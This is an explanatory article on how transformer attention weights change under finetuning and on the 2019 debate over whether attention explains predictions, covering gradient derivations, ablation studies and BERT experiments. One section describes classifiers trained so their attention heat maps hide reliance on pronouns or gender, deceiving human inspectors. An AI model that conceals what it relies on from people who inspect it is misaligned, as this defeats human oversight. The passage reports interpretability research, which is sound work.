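# How attention changes when transformers are finetuned, and what attention weights reveal

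## What attention weights are and how a training example changes them

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token from the ones before it. Attention is the step at which one token draws information from others. The model computes an attention weight for each of those other tokens, a share between 0 and 1, and mixes their information in those proportions. Attention predates the transformer. *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (Galassi, Lippi and Torroni, 2019) traces its use with language to a translation system by Bahdanau and colleagues, where it assisted a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent network and relied on attention instead.

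Attention weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat-map over the text, so people read them as a record of what the model relied on. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned this as a possible side benefit of their design. Researchers have disputed whether this interpretation is sound since 2019, when experimenters altered the attention weights of text classifiers without changing their answers. Finetuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, adds another complication because it changes the attention weights, and not always in one direction. For example, training on pairs of instructions and good responses first raises and then lowers how often a model relies on the text in its prompt.

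### One attention head

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, count the total heads in three fairly small open models: 272 in Gemma-3-4B, 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-4B.

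Inside a head, three learned matrices convert each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Take the token whose vector the head is updating, and call its query q. For every token j that it may draw on, with key k_j and value v_j, the head computes a score s_j and a weight α_j, and from these an output o:

s_j = q·k_j / √d

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

o = Σ_j α_j v_j

Here d is the number of entries in the query. The middle line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of value vectors. The layer multiplies this average by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's own vector. Models that generate text from left to right set the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a weight of 0.

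Because the weights sum to 1, a token can gain weight only if others lose it, and a head must assign all of its weight even when no token holds useful information. The index j refers to a position in the text, not strictly to a word. By the tenth layer, the vector at that position already contains information from other tokens, so a head that puts a large weight there may be retrieving information that came from elsewhere in the sentence.

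### How one training example moves a score

Finetuning is gradient descent on next-token loss. The loss L is the sum, over the tokens of the target answer, of the negative log of the probability the model gave each token. Training computes the derivative of L with respect to each parameter and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that reduces L. Full finetuning updates every parameter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains fewer parameters. It freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. *LoRA* corrected only the attention matrices, whereas *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the method with a correction in every linear layer.

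To see what a single example does to attention, fix one head and one position and ask how L changes with s_j. Let g = ∂L/∂o, the direction in which a change in the head's output would raise the loss fastest. Because o is a weighted sum, the effect of each weight on the loss is simple:

∂L/∂α_k = g·v_k

Raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others. For the softmax, ∂α_k/∂s_j equals α_j(1 − α_j) when k = j, and −α_k α_j otherwise. The chain rule adds up these effects over all tokens:

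∂L/∂s_j = α_j (g·v_j − Σ_k α_k g·v_k) = α_j g·(v_j − o)

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives this result. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) also derives it, with an extra factor of 1/√d because Litman differentiates with respect to the score before scaling. Both papers compare the result to the "advantage" in reinforcement learning, which measures how much better one option is than the average of the current choices.

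Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so s_j rises when g·v_j is lower than g·o. This means attention to a token rises when its value vector lowers the loss more than the current mixture does. A helpful token still loses attention if the mixture as a whole is more helpful. The gradient is also proportional to α_j, so a token with almost no attention receives almost no gradient, however useful its contents. When one token holds nearly all the weight, o is nearly equal to v_j, so their difference and the gradient are close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by √d because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients are tiny.

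Suppose the right answer to a question is "Lyon" and a head draws on two tokens. "Lyon", in the supplied text, has weight 0.2 and value (2, 0), and a full stop has weight 0.8 and value (0, 1). The output is then (0.4, 0.8). Let g be (−1, 0), meaning that the loss falls as the first entry of the output grows. Then g·v is −2 for "Lyon" and 0 for the full stop, and g·o is −0.4. The gradient on the score of "Lyon" is 0.2 × (−2 + 0.4) = −0.32, and the gradient on the score of the full stop is 0.8 × (0 + 0.4) = +0.32. With a step size of 0.5, the score of "Lyon" rises by 0.16 and that of the full stop falls by 0.16, so the weights become about 0.26 and 0.74. If "Lyon" had started with a weight of 0.001, the same step size would have raised its weight to about 0.001002.

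The step changes the values as well. Agarwal and colleagues show that each value vector moves by −η α_j g, where η is the step size, summed over the positions that draw on it. They describe a feedback loop in which a helpful value gains attention, the extra attention makes it adapt more to the position using it, and it becomes more helpful. In the example, however, the first step shrinks the lead of "Lyon" in the first entry from 2 to 1.7. The value of "Lyon" moves from (2, 0) to (2.1, 0), but the full stop has four times the weight, so its value moves further, from (0, 1) to (0.4, 1). Training can thus lower the loss by putting useful information in the values of positions that already receive attention, and an attention map would not show this. Agarwal and colleagues report something similar in small trained models, where the attention patterns looked settled while the value vectors kept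 improving the predictions.

With three or more tokens, a token's weight can fall even when its score rises. For example, if the weights are 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39, and the first two tokens are equally helpful while the third is harmful, the second token's score rises sixty times as much as the first's. After the softmax, the first token's weight is lower than before.

The formula is exact for one head at one moment, but training changes scores indirectly, by adjusting the matrices that produce all the queries and keys. A token that gets little attention can therefore gain more because its key resembles the key of a token that does receive gradient. The analysis by Agarwal and colleagues also leaves out other heads, other layers, and the Adam optimizer, which rescales the steps.

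*Look at Where You Think* (2026) applies the same kind of first-order estimate to a full model, Qwen3.5-4B, answering questions about images. The estimate predicts how one step of reinforcement learning would shift the attention of ten heads toward the relevant evidence. In groups of sampled answers that included both right and wrong ones, the gradient from rewarding correct outcomes was about 18 times as large as the gradient from a separate attention term. But it was almost at right angles to the direction that would have moved attention toward the evidence (the cosine was between −0.04 and 0.04), so a large update can leave attention to the evidence roughly unchanged.

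### What "the model uses this token" can mean

Saying that a model "uses" a token may mean that the token's attention weight is large, that the output would change without the token, or only that readers find an explanation convincing when it highlights the token. In practice, one of these can be true while another is false.

A large weight on a short value vector adds little to the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, checked this on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. BERT's input format ends each paragraph with a separator token, which received very large weights. Its value vectors were short after multiplication by the head's final matrix, and the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Heads probably put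 their weight on the separator when no other token has information they can use. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) also finds large weights paired with short vectors in a newer kind of language model, for an extra token added to absorb spare attention.

A short value vector can still matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) points out that when most tokens put large weights on the same position, the value vector there acts as a constant that the head adds everywhere. Rotating the head outputs toward that vector improved the models' performance.

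The direct way to find out whether a model's output depends on something is to ablate it, which means removing or neutralising it and seeing what changes. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define a passage as influencing an answer if blocking attention to it makes the answer less probable. Sok and colleagues ablate heads instead of tokens, starting with the heads that put the most weight on the token that opens every sequence. Pruning Gemma-3-4B by 12.5% in this way lowered its average accuracy on eight benchmarks only from 0.648 to 0.641. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B by 25% lowered its accuracy from 0.673 to 0.631 and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.71 to 20.55. Sok and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained with the opening token did much worse without it, so the token can be important even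 where many of the heads that attend heavily to it can be removed with little loss.

Ablating one part of a model can fail to show what it does if another part does the same job. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) observes that removing either part then changes little, while removing both changes a lot. A small effect from a single removal is therefore weak evidence that the part does nothing.

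In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. They imagine a heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since a sensible-looking map would signal a correct answer, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would not need it. They also think that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between models, tasks and individual inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders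 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the graded view.

### Ways of summarising attention

A model with 1,024 heads produces 1,024 sets of weights for every token, so every experiment has to summarize them, and the choice of summary can determine the result.

The simplest way to present attention weights is to show those of one head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the model Phi-3.5-mini a report of a football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. While the model wrote its answer, head 4 in layer 19 put large weights on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the kicker's three field goals. Two other heads put large weights on apparently unrelated parts of the report. The weights from head 4 would make a very persuasive picture, but a researcher who printed only those would have selected them for that reason.

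Averaging over all heads and layers avoids having to choose a head, but treats every head as equally informative. In the same example, the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Averaging also hides changes in individual heads. If finetuning moves one head's weight on a passage from 0.05 to 0.95, the average over 1,024 heads rises by less than 0.001. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the plain average predicted the effects of ablation quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, and cite earlier work in which it worked well for some models and badly for others. They then learned a separate coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. On new examples, the weighted combination predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that run many ablations for each example. Attention weights therefore carry information about influence, but some heads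 carry far more of it than others.

The weights on a passage of many tokens can be combined in different ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the weights over the passage and average over the tokens of the answer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also divides by the size of the region, which gives the average weight per token, and keeps a separate figure for each head.

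The total attention weight on a passage and the average weight per token can rank two passages in opposite orders. Suppose a 400-token document receives a total weight of 0.40 and a 10-token question receives 0.10. The document gets four times as much attention as the question in total, but a tenth as much per token (0.001 against 0.01). A total tends to grow with the length of the passage, and an average doesn't show when a single word receives 0.39 of the 0.40.

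Both figures also depend on attention outside the passage. If a head moves weight from the opening token to the rest of the prompt, increasing every other token's weight by the same factor, the document's total rises even though its ratio to the question's total stays the same. *Look at Where You Think* avoids this problem by comparing attention on the evidence with attention on an equally large stretch of background. But that ratio is the same whether the head puts 80% of its weight on the two together or 0.8%.

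## Text classifiers whose attention was altered without changing the answer

The text classifiers in the 2019 dispute mostly had a single attention layer with a single head, so each text had one set of weights, with no need to choose among heads or average over them. Most were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a vector forward from each word to the next. The most common kind, the bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), processes the text in both directions and joins the two vectors at each word into a hidden state. The hidden states serve as the value vectors, and a final layer converts their weighted sum into a prediction. Much of the dispute concerns the fact that each hidden state already contains information about other words before attention weights it.

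### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and a very different set of weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on ten English datasets, including film reviews, hospital discharge notes and questions about news stories.

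Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how far the prediction moves when the word is removed. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the IMDB film reviews, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of pairs. On 20 Newsgroups, where the model sorts messages into hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately and kept the same attention mechanism, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

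Noise may explain part of the low figures. A long review contains many words with almost no weight, and τ counts the order of two such words as heavily as the order of "waste" and "the". Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but replied that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and that agreement was generally much higher. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used the Pearson correlation instead, in which the largest weights dominate. For a similar LSTM they got 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, but only 0.19 on pairs of questions from Quora. So on some datasets the disagreement was probably mostly about the order of words with little weight.

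*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, reports that *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement among them. If the other methods disagree with one another, a low correlation between attention and one of them is weak evidence against attention.

Jain and Wallace also altered the weights directly. They kept the hidden states of a trained model, shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was often small, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon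 divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For a large share of texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a negative film review, which the model scored 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. The original attention weights were highest on "waste", but the score was still 0.01 with adversarial weights that were highest on "was". Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that a heat map of the original weights would be misleading, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word responsible for the score.

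The results differed on one dataset. When the model classified a discharge note as belonging to a patient with diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are almost enough to establish the diagnosis.

### Why many weightings give one answer

To imitate the review with two hidden states, let the state at "waste" be (2, 1) and the state at "was" be (1.9, 1.1). The final layer multiplies the entries by −2 and −0.5, adds them, and applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to get the probability that the review is positive. With all the attention weight on "waste", the sum is −4.5 and the probability is 0.011. With all of it on "was", they are −4.35 and 0.013. The two weightings don't overlap, so their divergence is the maximum of 0.69, yet the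 predictions differ by less than 0.002.

If the state at "was" is (−1, 0) instead, weights of 0.9 on "waste" and 0.1 on "was" give a probability of 0.02. Swapping the two weights raises the probability to 0.79, and the review counts as positive.

In general, moving from weights α to weights α′ changes the output of the attention layer by

o′ − o = Σ_j (α′_j − α_j) v_j

The changes in attention weight sum to zero, so any component the value vectors share cancels out, and only the differences between the vectors can change the output.

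Changing the attention weights can also leave the prediction the same when the values are not similar, because the final layer of a two-class model reduces every hidden state to one number. If three words have the numbers −6, −4 and −2, then putting all the weight on the middle word gives −4, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so its weights can vary in 177 independent directions without changing the prediction, as long as no weight becomes negative. The logistic function allows even more variation, because every sum below about −3.9 gives a probability under 0.02. A search that starts at a probability of 0.01 with a tolerance of 0.01 can use all of these sums.

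Mohankumar and colleagues checked whether real hidden states are as similar as those in the first example. They measured the cosine between each state and the average state of its text, which is 1 when all states point the same way. The mean was between 0.43 and 0.77 for their LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on this similarity, which cut it by 71% to 93% and left accuracy comparable on most datasets. In these models, the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%, and shuffling the weights changed the output substantially. Much of the insensitivity that Jain and Wallace found therefore came from the LSTM encoder.

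The arithmetic proves that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, so a heat map shows only one of many sets of weights that fit. It does not prove that the word "waste" was unimportant. The state at "was" may resemble the state at "waste" because the recurrent network carried information from "waste" to "was", and deleting "waste" from the review would then change both states. The arithmetic also does not show that weights are misleading in a model whose states are distinct.

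### Removing hidden states until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided part of this problem by testing only whether the weights rank the hidden states, rather than the original words, by their importance to the decision. Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating, with five or ten classes. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1.

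A short calculation shows what to expect. Removing token k changes the output of the layer by

o′ − o = α_k / (1 − α_k) · (o − v_k)

Removing a token with a large attention weight can have a large effect, but the effect also depends on how far the token's value is from the mixture. If the value equals the mixture, removing the token changes nothing, even at a weight of 0.9. During training, the gradient on the token's attention score also depends on this difference.

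Some of the classifiers weighted whole sentences in their last attention layer. In the recurrent version, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted class in about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence changed it in about 2% to 5%. The weights were therefore informative, but in most texts neither removal changed the class. Even when the top sentence's weight exceeded the random one's by 0.4, removing either often had nearly the same effect. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to classify it.

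Removing sentences one at a time doesn't show their combined effect, so the researchers then removed hidden states cumulatively until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these models, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of all texts.

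That comparison favours the gradient somewhat. A gradient has a sign, so it separates states that support the predicted class from states that count against it, whereas an attention weight is always positive and mixes the two. A model may give a large weight to evidence against its prediction, and removing that evidence first would strengthen the prediction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) adds a separate requirement that a faithful explanation identify whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, whereas earlier tests had measured only how important the feature was. A raw attention weight does not meet this requirement, even when its size is right.

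The encoder again made a large difference. In recurrent models with attention over all the words of a text, the decision often stayed the same until most of the hidden states had been removed. It changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Recurrent networks seem to spread the evidence for a class over many positions. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe indicator of it, which is a milder claim than the one in the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

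### Retraining the whole model

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their evidence from altered weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overwrote those weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be an explanation without being the only one.

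Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, the first of which checks whether a task needs attention. They trained BiLSTMs in which every hidden state always got the same weight, and compared the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Uniform weights lowered it only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. If a model performs as well without learned attention, altering its attention is bound to change little, and the result can't show how attention works in tasks that need it, so they dropped both datasets. Among the datasets they kept, F1 fell most on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

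Next they trained the same model from eight random starting points to find out how much the attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable. On discharge notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights differed widely between runs, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for these notes were less remarkable than they looked.

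The remaining tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete BiLSTM whose loss rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions and for moving its attention weights away from the original's. A coefficient λ set the balance:

loss = (distance between predictions) − λ · (divergence between weights)

They also froze the attention weights of a trained BiLSTM and used them in a simple network that processes each word on its own. If the weights mark important words, they should help a network that has no other access to context. The adversary's weights should help just as much if they are equally good explanations.

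| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, own weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
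| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did far worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets, and on IMDB and SST it did worse than with no learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, anemia, to the high share of positive examples and to an adversary that had diverged less from the original.

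This is good evidence that ordinary training produces weights with information about which words matter, but weaker evidence that those weights explain the BiLSTM. A BiLSTM computes its weights after processing the entire text, so the pattern of weights can itself reveal the answer. Bibal and colleagues describe a related finding, in which attention concentrated on meaningless tokens added to every document.

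The adversarial models also support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On IMDB, one model's attention weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum, yet its F1 score was 0.905, no worse than the original model's. Diabetes was again the exception. At a divergence of 0.646, the score fell to 0.690, below the score with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but say that overwriting the weights separately for each text had made it seem much easier than it is.

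An adversary is a different model, however, and it may have learned to store the relevant information at other positions. If so, its attention weights could describe how it works as accurately as the original's weights describe the original. When two models give the same answers with different attention, the answers alone don't show how each model reached them, but both models' weights may still be accurate.

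### Models trained to hide what they use

Proving that weights misdescribe a model requires a case where somebody knows what the model relies on. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, constructed such cases. They chose tasks that a model cannot do well without certain words, called those words impermissible, and added a penalty to the training loss:

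R = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the impermissible words. The penalty is zero when m is 0 and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

In the clearest task, the model labels Wikipedia biographies as male or female, and the label depends only on the pronouns. A BiLSTM trained without pronouns was right 63.3% of the time. Trained normally with pronouns, it was always right and put 96.8% of its attention weight on them. With the penalty, it was still always right but put less than 0.000001% of its attention weight on the pronouns.

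Pruthi and colleagues then set the pronouns' weights to zero in the penalised BiLSTM, and it still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly. The recurrent layers had copied the pronouns' information into the states of other words before attention was applied. A simpler model, with no layer between the word vectors and attention, could not copy information between words. Its accuracy stayed at 99.2% with 0.8% of the weight on pronouns, but fell to about 50% when that weight was set to zero. The model had learned longer vectors for the pronouns to compensate for their small weight, since 0.8% of the weight on a vector a hundred times as long contributes as much as 80% on the original.

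The manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues attached a neutral Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalized attention to any word in the review. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%. BERT, the only transformer among their classifiers, fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%, even though the penalty applied to whichever head put the most weight on the review.

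They also tested whether such weights would fool people. Three graduate students looked at heat maps from classifiers that used gender to sort short biographies into physicians and surgeons. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated heat maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Three people is a very small sample, but their answers were nearly unanimous. The adversarial attention of Wiegreffe and Pinter also hid the use of gender, but it was rated only 1.00 because it usually put all the weight on one uninformative word.

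This shows that a recurrent network can still use a word when its attention weight on that word is near zero. It does not show how often that happens when nobody trains for it. In the biographies task, ordinary training put between 81% and nearly 100% of the weight on the pronouns, as one would hope. Pruthi and colleagues reasonably conclude that any insight from attention depends on knowing the training objective.

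### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments used text classification, and Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, objected that attention contributes little there. In a classifier of single texts, the score of each hidden state depends only on that state and on fixed parameters, so they regard the attention layer as a gate that lets some states through more than others. Training with uniform weights lowered their IMDB model's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%. In translating image captions from English to German, BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell by 10.4 points from 31.3.

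In the SNLI model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives a weighted sum of the first sentence's states, and the second sentence affects the result only through the weights. Uniform weights therefore remove the second sentence's influence, and the resulting 33.9% accuracy is about what guessing among three classes would give. The experiment shows that the weights carried necessary information, but not that a large weight marks an important word. Jain and Wallace's correlations between attention weights and gradients were about as weak on SNLI (0.36 to 0.42) as on film reviews.

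Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) returned to Serrano and Smith's narrower question with a different measure in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weight and estimated each group's mutual information with the model's output, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the output. Then they tested whether higher-ranked groups had more mutual information, using a version of τ that counts mistakes among the largest weights more heavily. For a BiLSTM with additive attention, the kind used in most of the 2019 experiments, τ averaged 0.92. It fell by no more than 0.09 when they trained adversaries by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. Attention rank and mutual information agreed poorly where the weights were nearly equal.

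They also tested which part of the model adapts. When they froze the hidden states and trained a new attention layer, it again attended to the informative states. When they froze the attention weights and trained the rest, the agreement dropped on every dataset, usually by a lot. At least in these networks, then, training shifted attention toward the informative states more than it moved information into the states that already received attention.

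The result is more favourable to attention than those of 2019, but it answers a narrower question. It describes the average over a dataset, and a hidden state can contain information about the output without the output depending on it. Wen and colleagues say that they have not connected the hidden states back to the words. Scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use, also did much worse than additive attention, averaging 0.45 against 0.80 over all encoders.

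Bibal and colleagues found in 2022 that most contributions to the debate used different architectures and only one or two self-chosen tasks, and that there was no settled way to evaluate faithfulness. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) still described the debate as ongoing, but the experiments can settle part of it. Learned weights help a simple network and pick out the more informative states, and removing the top weight matters more often than removing one at random, so the strong claim that the weights are arbitrary has not held up. Jain and Wallace's warning against presenting a heat map as the reason for a prediction still holds, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept it for anyone who wants a single faithful account. The gap between the two positions depends largely on how much the encoder mixes words before attention weights them.

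Transformers mix words in every layer, so beyond the first layer, as in a BiLSTM, the weight on a position is not a weight on that word alone. The 2019 percentages do not carry over to transformers, because a transformer has many heads and none is the only path from the text to the answer. The algebra still applies to each head, so moving weight between similar value vectors changes the head's output little, whether an experimenter or training moves it.

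A change in attention after finetuning may therefore have no effect on what a model does. When Wiegreffe and Pinter set λ to zero, they trained new models only to reproduce the original's predictions, not to change its attention. The weights still differed from the original's by an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.10, so a shift of that size after finetuning could come from retraining alone.

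## Which layers and tokens gain attention when BERT and later models are finetuned

Early comparisons of a transformer's attention before and after finetuning used BERT, whose smaller version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. BERT's input begins with a classification token. When researchers finetune BERT as a classifier, they add an output layer that predicts the class from that token's final vector, so any information the classifier uses from the text has to reach that token.

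### BERT before and after finetuning

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, finetuned BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. One task is to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and the other six are to compare two texts, for example to decide whether one follows from the other. They compared each head with its pretrained version by treating all its attention weights on an input as one vector and taking the cosine between the two versions, averaged over up to 1,000 examples per task. The last two layers changed most on every task except judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

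Kovaleva and colleagues inferred that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind the rise in scores, which averaged 35.9 points, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. The pretrained model scored close to chance on several tasks, probably because its output layer was still untrained, so part of the rise may come from training that layer. The layers that change most also aren't necessarily the ones that matter most.

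The cosine also depends mostly on the largest weights. Suppose a token's attention weights are 0.90 on the separator, 0.01 on a negation word and 0.09 on a third token, and finetuning changes them to 0.86, 0.05 and 0.09. The negation word's weight has risen fivefold, but the cosine is still 0.999.

Kovaleva and colleagues also measured attention to particular kinds of word. For each head, they summed the weight a word received from all tokens and divided by the length of the input. After finetuning, some heads gave more weight to nouns and direct objects on three tasks, and some gave more to negation words when the model had to judge whether a sentence answers a question. But these weights were negligible compared with those on the classification and separator tokens. Even in the last layer, the classification token put its largest weight on the separator in four tasks, including judging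 film reviews, and on punctuation in the other three.

In individual examples, attention can look more sensible after finetuning. *75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019) finetuned BERT to parse sentences and compared the attention on one English sentence. Before finetuning, a head in layer 11 attended mostly to previous words and punctuation. Afterwards, it attended more to neighbouring word pieces, prepositions, articles and adjectives. Thirteen other heads behaved similarly. In *Attention Flows*, DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020) built a tool that traces the strongest attention backwards from the classification token. In a question about what the people of Jacksonville are called, the finetuned model attended from "what" to the answer, and the pretrained model did not. When two sentences were not paraphrases, attention gathered on the phrases that distinguished them. These are good illustrations, but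 anyone who looks through 144 heads for a sensible pattern will probably find one.

In *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) chose in advance which attention pattern to look for. They studied negation scope, the words that a "no" or "not" applies to, and predicted that words in scope would put their largest weight on the negation word. This let them treat each head as a simple classifier and score it with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then finetuned models to label the words in scope, using 662 examples from Sherlock Holmes stories. For comparison, they finetuned other copies on a control task that used the same sentences but gave every word an arbitrary label to memorise. They repeated each training run ten times.

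| Model | Average head, pretrained | After the control task | After the negation task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

In Zhao and Bethard's experiments, the best head in BERT-base before finetuning was head 4 in layer 8. Its F1 rose from 53.8 to 67.7 after finetuning on the negation task but stayed at about 53 after the control task. The heads that started out best did not gain more than the others, and the largest gains were in layers 6 to 10, below the two layers that changed most in Kovaleva and colleagues' experiments. The results are compatible because Kovaleva and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is affected by any change in attention, while Zhao and Bethard measured only one kind of change.

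They also checked the heads on product and media reviews, where the annotators had followed different rules. The rankings of heads on the two collections agreed more after the negation task (Kendall's τ of 0.52) than before it (0.42) or after the control task (0.41). So BERT-base had probably learned something about negation that wasn't specific to Conan Doyle's style.

Finetuning BERT-large on negation scope improved its average attention head from 5.9 to 8.0, but training on the control task's arbitrary labels raised it to 8.3. Without the control task, the improvement would have looked like learning about negation. Yet BERT-large was slightly better than BERT-base at the negation task, with an F1 of 95.1 against 92.8. It must have represented scope in some other way, and Zhao and Bethard suggest looking at the value vectors.

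### Why a large weight on the separator can mean little

BERT already gives the separator token large attention weights before finetuning. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that more than half of pretrained BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to this token. The separator occurs twice in an input of about 128 tokens, so it would receive about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly.

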